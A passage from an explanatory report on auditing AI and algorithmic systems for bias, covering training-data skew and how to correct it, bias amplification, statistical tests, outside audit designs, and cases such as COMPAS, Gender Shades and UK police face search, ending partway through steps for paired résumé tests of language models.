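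The effect of skewed training data can also depend on which group is underrepresented. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise malignant lesions on seven mixes of patients, from all male to all female, and tested them on equal numbers of each sex. The standard model did substantially worse for women when at least 95% of the training patients were men, but about equally well for both sexes when 95% were women. With only five runs per mix, the researchers did not test for statistical significance. They also cite a 2022 study by Sies and colleagues of a commercial skin cancer model, which found no significant difference in performance between the sexes even though the training data were mostly male.

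In other cases the skew does pass into the model. Girrbach and colleagues took more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor", and measured how often each appeared in captions of pictures of women compared with pictures of men. They compared these figures with the associations in models trained on LAION data or similar images. A straight-line fit explained 57–71% of the variation in gender bias in CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, and about 64% in Stable Diffusion. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of non-white people.

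Models trained on identical data can have different biases. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten language models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. It measured how often each model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. The overall score varied by 3.94 percentage points across the ten models, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points.

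### What can remove the skew before the decision

A developer can correct for skewed records without changing any of them. One method, reweighting, makes some records count for more during training. Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, use this standard formula:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group and outcome)

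Suppose a lender's records cover 500 people from each of two groups, and the lender approved 400 from Group A and 200 from Group B. Each approved member of Group B gets a weight of 1.5 (0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.2), and each approved member of Group A gets 0.75. After weighting, both groups have an approval rate of 60%, but an auditor who looked only at the raw records would still find 80% and 40%.

A developer can also constrain the training itself. Inácio and colleagues tested a method that fits a series of models, each time correcting for the ways the earlier ones broke a chosen fairness rule. They simulated loan applicants from a richer and a poorer group, added further bias to most of their 16 scenarios, and ranked the methods. When all the data was available at once, a constraint on the demographic parity gap ranked first for fairness in every scenario, but never for predictive performance. The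 fairness result is partly built in, because that gap was one of the two measures in the fairness score. The ranks also show only which method did best, not whether it did well enough.

A fairness constraint has to suit the kind of bias in the data. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, studied data with too few favourable examples from one group. They proved that a developer who requires equal true positive rates can, under certain conditions, recover the best classifier for the true population. Reweighting can do the same, but requiring equal selection rates cannot. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends the result but describes the data in the original proof as stylized, so a developer cannot assume that real records meet the conditions.

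The last chance to intervene is the decision threshold, the score needed for a favourable decision. If a model scores able women ten points too low, a threshold of 60 for women and 70 for men would cancel the error. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) reports thousands of evaluations on tabular data, in which adjusting the most accurate model's decisions by group after training matched or beat every other fairness method tested. However, separate thresholds use the protected attribute in each decision, so they may count as disparate treatment. They also equalise errors only as measured against the recorded labels, so they would not have solved the problem of using cost as a proxy for illness.

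### Later training in language models

Language models first learn from huge quantities of text, in a stage called pre-training. Developers then refine them in post-training, using example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards for correct ones. A review of the pre-training text therefore covers only part of what shapes the finished model.

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared the language model OLMo 7B with Dolma, its open pre-training dataset. In the sample of Dolma studied, only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The pre-trained model under-represented women further, but a version with two rounds of post-training over-represented them in most occupations. The average distance from an even split between the sexes was 25 percentage points in the data, 35 in the pre-trained model and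 25 in the final one. This average ignores direction, so on its own it would suggest that the final model simply reproduced its data.

A similar shift appears in the newer OLMo 3. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had four versions of the model write 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the worker's sex. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning on example answers as in the pre-trained version, and 3.14 times as high after the final stage. If the pre-trained version had written about women half the time, the final version would have done so 76% of the time. This shift would have been hard to predict from the fine-tuning data, in which female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones and most mentions of these occupations referred to men.

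Stereotypes about particular jobs remained, and carpenters were the least likely to be women. Pre-trained models are not trained to follow instructions, so both teams had to word their prompts differently for them, and that wording may account for part of the shift.

Yahia and colleagues found much less change when they measured preferences between paired sentences instead of free writing. In one model, the preference for stereotypes mostly formed in the first 7% of pre-training and then stayed roughly level. Post-training strengthened stereotypes about professions by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and weakened them by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. These findings are compatible with the others if post-training changes what a model usually writes but leaves older associations in place. An auditor therefore has to test the finished model on the task it will perform.

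### Why balanced data do not guarantee fairness

The second argument fails, first because deleting the protected attribute does not guarantee an unbiased model. Ceccon and colleagues did not give any of their models this attribute as an input, so every gap in the table arose without it. As they removed the strongest proxies one at a time, mislabelling did less and less damage.

Equal numbers of records do not help if the labels for one group are worse. Women made up 46% of the chest X-ray data, yet flipping a fifth of their positive labels raised the gap from 1 point to 9. In six of eight comparisons, the gap was smaller when a group with this much mislabelling was left out of the training data completely than when it was included. Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs, so they don't justify excluding any group, but they suggest that a developer who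 collects more records for a neglected group should check the labels before adding them.

The task may also be harder for one group than another. In the skin lesion experiments, models did best for patients aged 50 or younger, regardless of the age mix of the training data, perhaps because wrinkles and pigment changes hide the signs of disease on older skin. Raumanns and colleagues also cite a study by Klingenberg and colleagues, in which a model trained to detect Alzheimer's disease from equal numbers of men's and women's brain scans performed markedly better for women.

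Balancing the data can still reduce bias, though it may not remove it. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) reports more even results across racial groups from a balanced set of faces, but slightly lower overall accuracy. In *Fairness Without Labels* (2025), balancing the sexes during training cut the gap between them by 44.17% and raised accuracy by 6.53%.

### Bias amplification

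A model can also enlarge a small difference in its data, which researchers call bias amplification. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which deals with automated scoring of English learners' work, measures it as:

bias amplification = gap between groups in the predictions − gap between groups in the data

Suppose an employer hired 55% of applicants from Group A and 45% from Group B, and a model's only useful input is a proxy that reveals the group. If the model always predicts the more likely outcome, it will accept everyone in Group A and nobody in Group B. The gap in hiring rates grows from 10 percentage points to 100, an amplification of 90 points. No model could make fewer errors with that input, so an auditor can't rely on accuracy to reveal the problem.

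Training can have a similar effect. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) show mathematically how standard training can settle on the majority's traits and neglect features that matter only for the minority, and how much more training it would take to learn them. The model's design also matters. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025), image generators were trained on celebrity photographs in which 58% of the faces were female. The basic model roughly reproduced that share, while deeper models exaggerated it.

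*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compares a medical language model's associations with those in its training text. The two contradicted each other in 65.6% of cases overall and 80% of those involving Black patients. The audit concludes that the model generated most of the bias itself. But ClinicalBERT's developers started from a model trained on other text, so some of these associations may have come from that text.

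To show that a model amplifies bias in its training data, an auditor has to compare the model with that data. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead compares language models with real-world statistics, and finds that they exaggerated 15–44% of the group effects it measured. One model associated minorities with higher marijuana use, but the survey data showed lower use. This is evidence that the model's association is false, but the model may have learned it from text that was just as wrong.

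### Testing the link directly

An auditor with enough access can test whether particular data caused a bias by retraining the model:

1. Train the model as the developer did, several times with different random seeds, and measure the gap between groups.
2. Change only the suspect data, for example by correcting a sample of labels or removing one source.
3. Retrain with the same settings and seeds.
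4. Compare the gaps on the same test records.

If the gap shrinks by clearly more than it varies between random seeds, the suspect data contributed to it. The auditor needs the data, the training code and test labels without the same fault. Removing records also makes the dataset smaller, so a careful auditor removes the same number at random in another run to see whether size alone explains the change.

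Retraining takes little compute for a model built on a table of loan applications but a great deal for a large language model. The auditor can retrain a smaller model instead, assuming that the larger one would respond in the same way. The random seed used in training can also change the results. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 small language models, each trained on a different mixture of text. On one test of stereotypes, a model with 75% of its text from one collection and 25% from another scored 63.49%, while models trained on either collection alone scored 61.92% and 60.97%. But each mixture had only one run. In the separate ten-seed experiment, the seed alone produced a standard deviation of 0.84 points on the same test, so chance could explain some of the difference.

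A second approach, training data attribution, estimates which examples drove a particular output. Its best-known tool is the influence function, which estimates how the output would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence of example z on output f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the direction in which the example's error changes the weights, ∇f is the direction in which the output responds to them, and H describes the curvature of the total training error. The auditor can rank the training examples by their estimated influence. The formula assumes a small change to a model that has finished learning. Large networks fit that assumption poorly, and their H is far too big to compute exactly. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes the approximations that have made the method usable on language models, and compares the effects of deleting, upweighting or rewriting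 the examples the method selects.

Other methods need less computation. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) nudges a model towards and away from an output and checks which training examples it then predicts better or worse, so it needs no separate calculation for each example. Its results agreed strongly with those from models retrained from scratch. Checking attributions by retraining also takes a lot of computation. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, it took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single GPU.

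Attribution methods can also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever type supports the claim they want to make. An auditor should therefore use more than one method and name them before seeing the results. Even a correct attribution does not show how to fix the model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that no theory yet predicts which changes to a dataset would produce a model with the desired behaviour, so developers still work by trial and error.

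### Why review the data at all

Data reviews are still worth doing because they can reveal the cause of a disparity, as examining the label did for the American health program. A developer can also review data before any model exists, when nobody has yet been harmed and correcting a label costs less than withdrawing a product.

A review can also reveal groups that are too small to test. If a system has decided only 20 cases from a group and approved half, the 95% margin of error on the approval rate is about 22 percentage points either way, so the auditor can say little about how the system treats that group. The auditor can count the group's training records without this uncertainty. If there are only 20 of those as well, the developer has little basis for claiming that the system works for the group, even though nobody can yet show that it fails.

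The main obstacle for auditors is access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports that competition is making AI companies more secretive about their data and model design. Some developers, including those of Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek, release part of this material, mainly the weights. Outsiders can test the weights but cannot search them for the original training records.

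OLMo is an exception because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and the versions of the model saved after each stage of training. This is why OLMo appears often in research on where bias comes from, and why much of the evidence about language models concerns fairly small ones. Thaler and colleagues think it reasonable to expect comparable biases in the data behind closed models, but outsiders cannot check this.

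Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. An auditor can use this summary to learn what kinds of sources a developer used, but not to check labels, count small groups or run a proxy test.

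## Comparing outcomes between groups from outside

An auditor who cannot see the training data can still compare how a system treats different groups. This requires a set of the system's outputs and a way to tell which group each person belongs to.

### Obtaining the outputs

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, describe five designs for auditing internet platforms. Four of them collect outputs.

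| Design | What the auditor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping audit | Runs a script that sends many queries to a website, or to the interface it offers to other programs (an API), and saves the results | The queries may not resemble those of real users, and the platform's terms may forbid them |
| Sock puppet audit | Writes programs that pose as users with chosen characteristics | It deceives the platform and feeds it false data |
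| Noninvasive user audit | Asks real users what they saw, or collects results they agree to share | Volunteers may not represent all users, and a difference between them can have many causes |
| Crowdsourced audit | Pays people, or recruits volunteers, to carry out set tasks and save the results | It can be expensive, and testers who pose as somebody else still feed the platform false data |

The remaining design is the code audit, in which the auditor reads the program's code. Sandvig and colleagues doubt that this would reveal much, because programmers are unlikely to write a line that openly penalises a race, and a program's behaviour depends on the data it receives. When the discussion site Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed about what it did, and some investigators resorted to running data through it to see the results.

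The best audit design depends on the system. A journalist from *The Atlantic* counted 76,897 film categories on Netflix by scraping its category pages, which were easy to request one after another. According to *AI Auditing*, lecture slides from Penn HCI at the University of Pennsylvania, Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that a search for a Black-sounding name was 25% more likely than one for a white-sounding name to bring up a Google ad hinting at an arrest record. Results that depend on a user's history are harder to study, because a sock puppet account has only the history the auditor gives it. Volunteers have real histories but may misremember what they saw, so screenshots or a browser plug-in give better evidence than a questionnaire.

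Sandvig and colleagues preferred crowdsourcing, partly because they feared that automated queries would break the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That risk eased in 2020, when a federal court held, in a case Sandvig helped to bring, that merely breaching a website's terms of service is not a crime under the Act.

Two of the best-known audits, the study of the American health program and ProPublica's study of criminal risk scores, used the operator's own records, which are not among the five designs. Auditors get such records through cooperation, a public-records request, a regulator or a court. The records cover real decisions about real people, including any decisions that staff changed. However, the operator may leave some records out, so the auditor should compare the total with an independent figure, such as the number of applications the company has reported elsewhere. The auditor should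 also ask for a breakdown by job, since pooled totals can hide differences.

### When nobody recorded the groups

Many companies have no data on race or other protected attributes, often because privacy law restricts collecting it. An auditor who invents the test cases can assign each one a group. With real cases, the auditor can ask people which group they belong to, though those who answer may differ from those who don't.

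Another option is to estimate each person's group. American lenders and regulators have used a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines surname and address:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname are Black, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in the applicant's area. Multiplying by four raises the odds that the applicant is Black from 3/7 to 12/7, which is a probability of 63%.

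Errors in estimating people's groups can hide a disparity. Suppose an employer selects 50% of Group A and 36% of Group B, an impact ratio of 0.72. The groups are equally large, and the auditor labels 80% of each group correctly. The people labelled A have a selection rate of 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 36%, or 47.2%, and those labelled B have a rate of 38.8%. The ratio becomes 0.82, so the employer passes the four-fifths rule only because of the auditor's mistakes. This calculation assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to the employer's decisions. If the employer favours certain districts and the auditor guesses race from addresses, the estimated gap could instead be too large.

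Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, propose building a complete test set from two incomplete sources. In their example, a bank knows each applicant's savings, occupation and loan outcome but not their race, while census data give race by occupation. A simple version of the method works as follows:

1. Draw a combination of savings, occupation and loan outcome from the bank's data.
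2. Assign a race at random, using the census shares for that occupation.
3. Repeat this until there are enough synthetic applicants.
4. Run the bank's system on them and compare its decisions by race.

In symbols, the method assumes that:

p(outcome, savings, occupation, race) = p(outcome, savings, occupation) × p(race | occupation)

The researchers tested this method and two similar ones on three public datasets, covering Americans' incomes, criminal defendants and German borrowers. They split each dataset into two tables with one column in common, built synthetic records from the tables, and compared fairness measures on the synthetic and real records. The measures were mostly close. The impact ratio for sex in the income data differed by as little as 0.002, but the differences for age in the German data were larger.

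The method assumes that, among people with the same occupation, race is unrelated to savings and to loan outcomes. In an invented example where this is false, a bank receives applications from 500 managers and 500 clerks, and in both occupations Group B has lower savings and fewer approvals. The synthetic data keep each occupation's overall approval rate but spread the approvals evenly across the groups.

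| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers approved, real data | 290 of 400 | 60 of 100 | |
| Clerks approved, real data | 125 of 250 | 75 of 250 | |
| All applicants, real data | 64% | 39% | 0.60 |
| Managers approved, synthetic data | 280 of 400 | 70 of 100 | |
| Clerks approved, synthetic data | 100 of 250 | 100 of 250 | |
| All applicants, synthetic data | 58% | 49% | 0.83 |

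The experiments were also easier than a real audit. Both tables described the same population, and in one test the shared column was family relationship. Its categories include "husband" and "wife", which reveal many people's sex. Occupation reveals much less about race. Ramineni and colleagues suggest that future work could calculate the range of results compatible with both sources. An auditor could rely on that range more safely than on a single figure, although it might be too wide to settle the question.

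### Whether the difference could be chance

Suppose an employer selects 200 of 400 applicants from Group A and 36 of 100 from Group B. The selection rates are 50% and 36%, and the impact ratio is 0.72. To find out whether chance could easily explain the difference, an auditor can calculate the two-sample z statistic:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate, 236/500 or 47.2%. The square root is 0.056, so z is 0.14/0.056, or about 2.5. If the groups had the same chance of selection, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time, and by convention auditors call a z outside that range statistically significant.

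With a quarter of the applicants, the verdict changes.

| | Full data | A quarter of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Group A selected | 200 of 400 | 50 of 100 |
| Group B selected | 36 of 100 | 9 of 25 |
| Impact ratio | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| z statistic | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 95% confidence interval for the gap | 3 to 25 points | −7 to 35 points |

The smaller sample does not show that the employer treats the groups equally. Its confidence interval includes both a gap of zero and a gap of 35 percentage points. An auditor should therefore calculate the necessary sample size before collecting data. With these selection rates and four times as many applicants from Group A as from Group B, a little over 600 applicants would give an 80% chance of a significant result.

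In very large samples, by contrast, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. If an employer selects 50% of 100,000 people in one group and 49.5% of 100,000 in another, z is 2.2, but the impact ratio is 0.99. An auditor should report the size of the difference as well as its significance.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. A thousand queries about the same ten invented applicants are not independent, so they reveal little about how a system treats anyone else.

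### Small and combined groups

A system can appear fair by sex and by ethnicity but treat a combination of the two badly. Here is an invented example with 100 applicants in each combination:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Group B | 40 | 60 | 50% |
| Both groups | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The impact ratio is 1 between men and women and between Group A and Group B. But it is 0.67 for women in Group A compared with women in Group B, with a z-score of 2.8.

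Testing every combination of characteristics makes real differences harder to detect, because each combination contains fewer people, and produces more false alarms, because there are more tests. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level where no real differences exist, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. A stricter threshold for each test reduces false alarms but misses more real differences. A sensible compromise is to name the most important combinations in advance and check any other surprising result on new data.

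The impact ratio is especially unreliable when a tiny group has the highest selection rate. If an employer selects all three applicants from one group, that group's rate is 100%, so every group with a rate below 80% fails the four-fifths rule. Similarly, if an auditor finds no errors in a small group, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, where n is the number of independent cases. For 30 cases, that is about 10%.

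A low number of applicants from one group may be a sign of a problem. *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand* (Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, 2024) describes an employer who hires 50 of 100 men and one of two women. The impact ratio is 1, but the auditor should ask why only two women applied. In another example, a company is known for not hiring women, so only very strong female candidates apply. If it then hires equal shares of men and women, it is holding women to a higher standard. Two of the paper's three authors work for Eticas.ai, which sells audits covering this wider context, so they have an interest in the argument, but their arithmetic is correct.

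### Why the choice of measure can decide the verdict

Galdon Clavell and colleagues divide the common measures into three families. The first compares how often each group receives a favourable outcome, the second compares error rates, and the third compares what the same prediction means for each group. A system can pass one kind of test and fail another, even with perfect data and very large samples.

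Suppose a tool flags people as likely to commit another crime, and it is used on two groups of 1,000. The base rate, meaning the share who do reoffend, is 50% in Group A and 20% in Group B. In both groups, the tool's precision is 75% and its hit rate, or true positive rate, is 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 120 |
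| Everyone flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged by mistake | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

The same share of flagged people reoffend in both groups, and the tool flags the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who would not reoffend, those in Group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in Group B.

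This follows from how the measures are related:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × hit rate

If precision and hit rate are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the tool produces no false positives or no hits. A developer can equalise them only by letting precision or hit rate differ between the groups. To bring Group A's false positive rate down to 5% while keeping its precision at 75%, the tool could flag only 100 people in that group, 75 of them correctly, and its hit rate there would fall from 60% to 15%.

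An auditor can also compare only people in similar circumstances, such as loan applicants with similar incomes. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe one such measure, conditional demographic disparity, which averages the gaps between groups within these subgroups. It is useful when the groups differ in ways that matter to the decision. But if discrimination has lowered one group's incomes, this comparison misses part of the effect of that discrimination.

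### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became famous through COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica reported on people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Its journalists obtained the risk scores through a public-records request and matched them with later criminal records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted 5 or more, which the program labels medium or high risk, as a prediction of reoffending. Its published counts give these results:

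| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Recorded as reoffending within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| Hit rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |

ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased because, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score. Such a score could contribute to a harsher decision about bail or sentencing. White defendants who reoffended were also more likely to have a low score than Black ones who did.

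The program's maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant much the same for both races. Precision was similar and, if anything, slightly higher for Black defendants. Northpointe considered the reoffending rate among people with a given score more relevant because a judge who sees a score does not yet know whether the person will reoffend. It attributed the difference in false positive rates to the difference in base rates.

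Under the formula, if COMPAS had had the same precision and hit rate for white defendants as for Black ones, the white false positive rate would have been 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. The difference in recorded base rates alone can therefore produce most of the gap. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, soon published proofs that an imperfect tool generally cannot meet both sides' standards when base rates differ.

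However, these proofs do not show that COMPAS was fair. Reoffending was measured by new criminal charges. If police were more likely to catch Black offenders, the recorded base rates exaggerate the real difference, and this error also affects Northpointe's measure. ProPublica's measure has the same weakness, because some of the people it counted as not reoffending may have reoffended without being arrested. In 2019 Matias Barenstein also showed that ProPublica had mistakenly included too many reoffenders in its data, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. Correcting this lowers the precision figures but barely changes the false positive rates.

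The two sides measured different things, so their calculations do not contradict each other. The false positive rate deserves particular weight in decisions about detention because a mistake can take away someone's liberty, but a court also needs scores that mean the same for everyone. An auditor should explain the choice of measure and publish the counts of correct and incorrect predictions for each group, so that readers who disagree can calculate another.

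### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Existing collections of faces contained few dark-skinned women, so the researchers assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled each face by sex and skin type, submitted the photographs to products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, and compared the error rates.

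A year later, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies.

| Company | Error, lighter-skinned men, first audit | Error, darker-skinned women, first audit | Error, darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |
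| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |

Overall accuracy had hidden the problem. In the first audit, Microsoft's product was wrong for 6.3% of all faces but about one in five darker-skinned women.

All three original companies had released new versions by the time of the follow-up, and the much higher error rates at Amazon and Kairos suggest that public attention helped. However, the companies differed in other ways, so this was not a controlled experiment. The follow-up also used the same photographs, so it could not show whether the improvements extended to other faces.

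Amazon objected that guessing a person's sex is a different task from recognising who the person is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests recognition itself. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* credits *Gender Shades* with prompting NIST's assessments of demographic differences, which began in 2019. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that these differences remain in NIST's September 2026 results for software that checks whether two photographs show the same person.

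### A test of police face search

British police use face recognition to identify unknown people in images from security cameras, phones and social media. The software compares each image with custody photographs in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 searches a month against roughly 19 million photographs.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software, made by Cognitec, that the Home Office commissioned. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. They had stated their own sex and ethnicity, so nobody had to guess. It then ran two kinds of search against a database of about 180,000 custody photographs:

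- In 3,513 searches, the database held another photograph of the person. The true positive rate is the share of these searches that found it.
- In 3,914 searches, the person was not in the database. The false positive rate is the share that returned somebody else.

The software gives each possible match a similarity score, and users can set a threshold below which it returns nothing. Without a threshold, it ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but large differences appeared when a threshold was set.

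| Group | People tested | False positives, threshold 0.8 | False positives, threshold 0.85 | True positives, threshold 0.8 | True positives, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 1.2% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| White women | 82 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
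| White men | 86 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. The rate for Black women was 9.9%, which a comparison by sex alone would have hidden. The true positive rates at that threshold were nearly equal, so an auditor who looked only at them would have found little wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false positives in every group, but the software then found 98% of Asian people in the database, 91% of white people and only 87% of Black people.

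A false positive in this system mainly affects the person whose custody photograph the software returns, who could become a suspect, rather than the person in the submitted image. To see who would be at risk, the laboratory recalculated its results as if the people in the submitted images had the same demographic make-up as the people police arrest. The first column below comes from the arrest numbers it used. The other columns show the make-up of the top results in searches for people who were not in the database.

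| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top matches, no threshold | Share of wrong top matches, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

With the threshold, Black women's share of the wrong matches was about nine times their share of arrests, even though the threshold reduced the number of wrong matches for every group. These shares would differ in real use, because the test database contained equal numbers from all six groups. The real database is also about a hundred times larger, which gives each search more chances of finding a lookalike.

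The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if its results don't vary between groups, or if the variation is either not statistically significant or makes no practical difference to the people concerned. The significance criterion is too generous on its own, because a system is more likely to meet it when fewer people are tested. At a threshold of 0.9, for example, the true positive rate was 90.1% for Black women and 83.0% for Black men. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The laboratory therefore did not list the seven-point gap as significant, though it might have done so with a few more volunteers.

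The test also had less data than the number of searches suggests, because the searches involved only 401 people. The laboratory reports a standard error of 0.5 percentage points for the overall false positive rate, but it would have been about 0.26 if all 3,914 searches for absent people had been independent.

The photographs were mostly clear, unlike many images from security cameras, and the test covered only the software. The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check any match, and that police need other evidence before they act on it. It has bought a replacement algorithm that it says police can use at settings with no significant demographic variation, and it has asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter. Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated the software several times since, according to Biometric Update, so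 these results may not apply to its current product.

The bias found in the published test had already been known for over a year, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, which also reports that police forces successfully argued against a measure to reduce the bias because the measure produced fewer potential suspects. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Essex Police was more cautious with a different use of the technology, live face recognition, which it paused after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police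 use* (2026).

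## Paired tests that change one attribute

A paired test submits two inputs that differ only in a signal of a protected attribute. If the outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the signal caused the difference. An auditor can therefore use a paired test to rule out an employer's explanation that one group has a lower selection rate because its members were less qualified.

### Field experiments on employers

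Some researchers have run such tests with people, sending matched Black and White actors to job interviews. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan point out three weaknesses of this method: two actors never match in everything an employer might notice, they know the purpose of the study and may act accordingly, and using them is expensive. Experiments that use written applications instead, which social scientists call correspondence experiments, largely avoid these problems.

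Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with 4,870 invented résumés. Most employers received four résumés, a stronger pair and a weaker pair. In each pair, one résumé had a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other had a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington. The four résumés differed, but the researchers assigned the names at random, so the two groups of applicants were equally qualified on average. They chose names that were distinctive of one race in Massachusetts birth records, and dropped those that people surveyed in Chicago did not associate with the expected race.

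Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, used the same idea to study particular companies. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each of 108 large firms, with each job at a firm in a different county. For each job, they sent up to four pairs of applications, usually a day or two apart. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other had a distinctively white name. They also varied age, sex and other characteristics at random.

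| | Bertrand and Mullainathan | Kline and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 4,870 | 83,643 |
| Employers responding, White names | 9.65% | 25.1% |
| Employers responding, Black names | 6.45% | 23.0% |
| Gap | 3.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.92 |

In the first experiment, a White name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of work experience did. In the second, the impact ratio was well above four-fifths, but the probability of a gap that large arising by chance was below 10⁻³². The four-fifths rule is therefore a poor test of whether employers respond to race at all.

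An average can also hide discrimination in both directions. The firms in the second experiment contacted men and women about equally often overall, but some favoured men and others favoured women. The gap in contact rates between men and women had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across firms.

### Moving the method to language models

An auditor can send a language model exactly the same résumé under two names, because a model that keeps no memory between requests cannot notice the repetition. The auditor can also repeat the test thousands of times at little cost. The steps are:

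1. Collect real or realistic applications and remove existing signals of the attribute, such as names, titles and pronouns.
2. Create versions that differ only in the chosen signal, using many names for each group so that no single name decides the result.
3. Submit each version in a separate request, with the same instructions that the employer uses.
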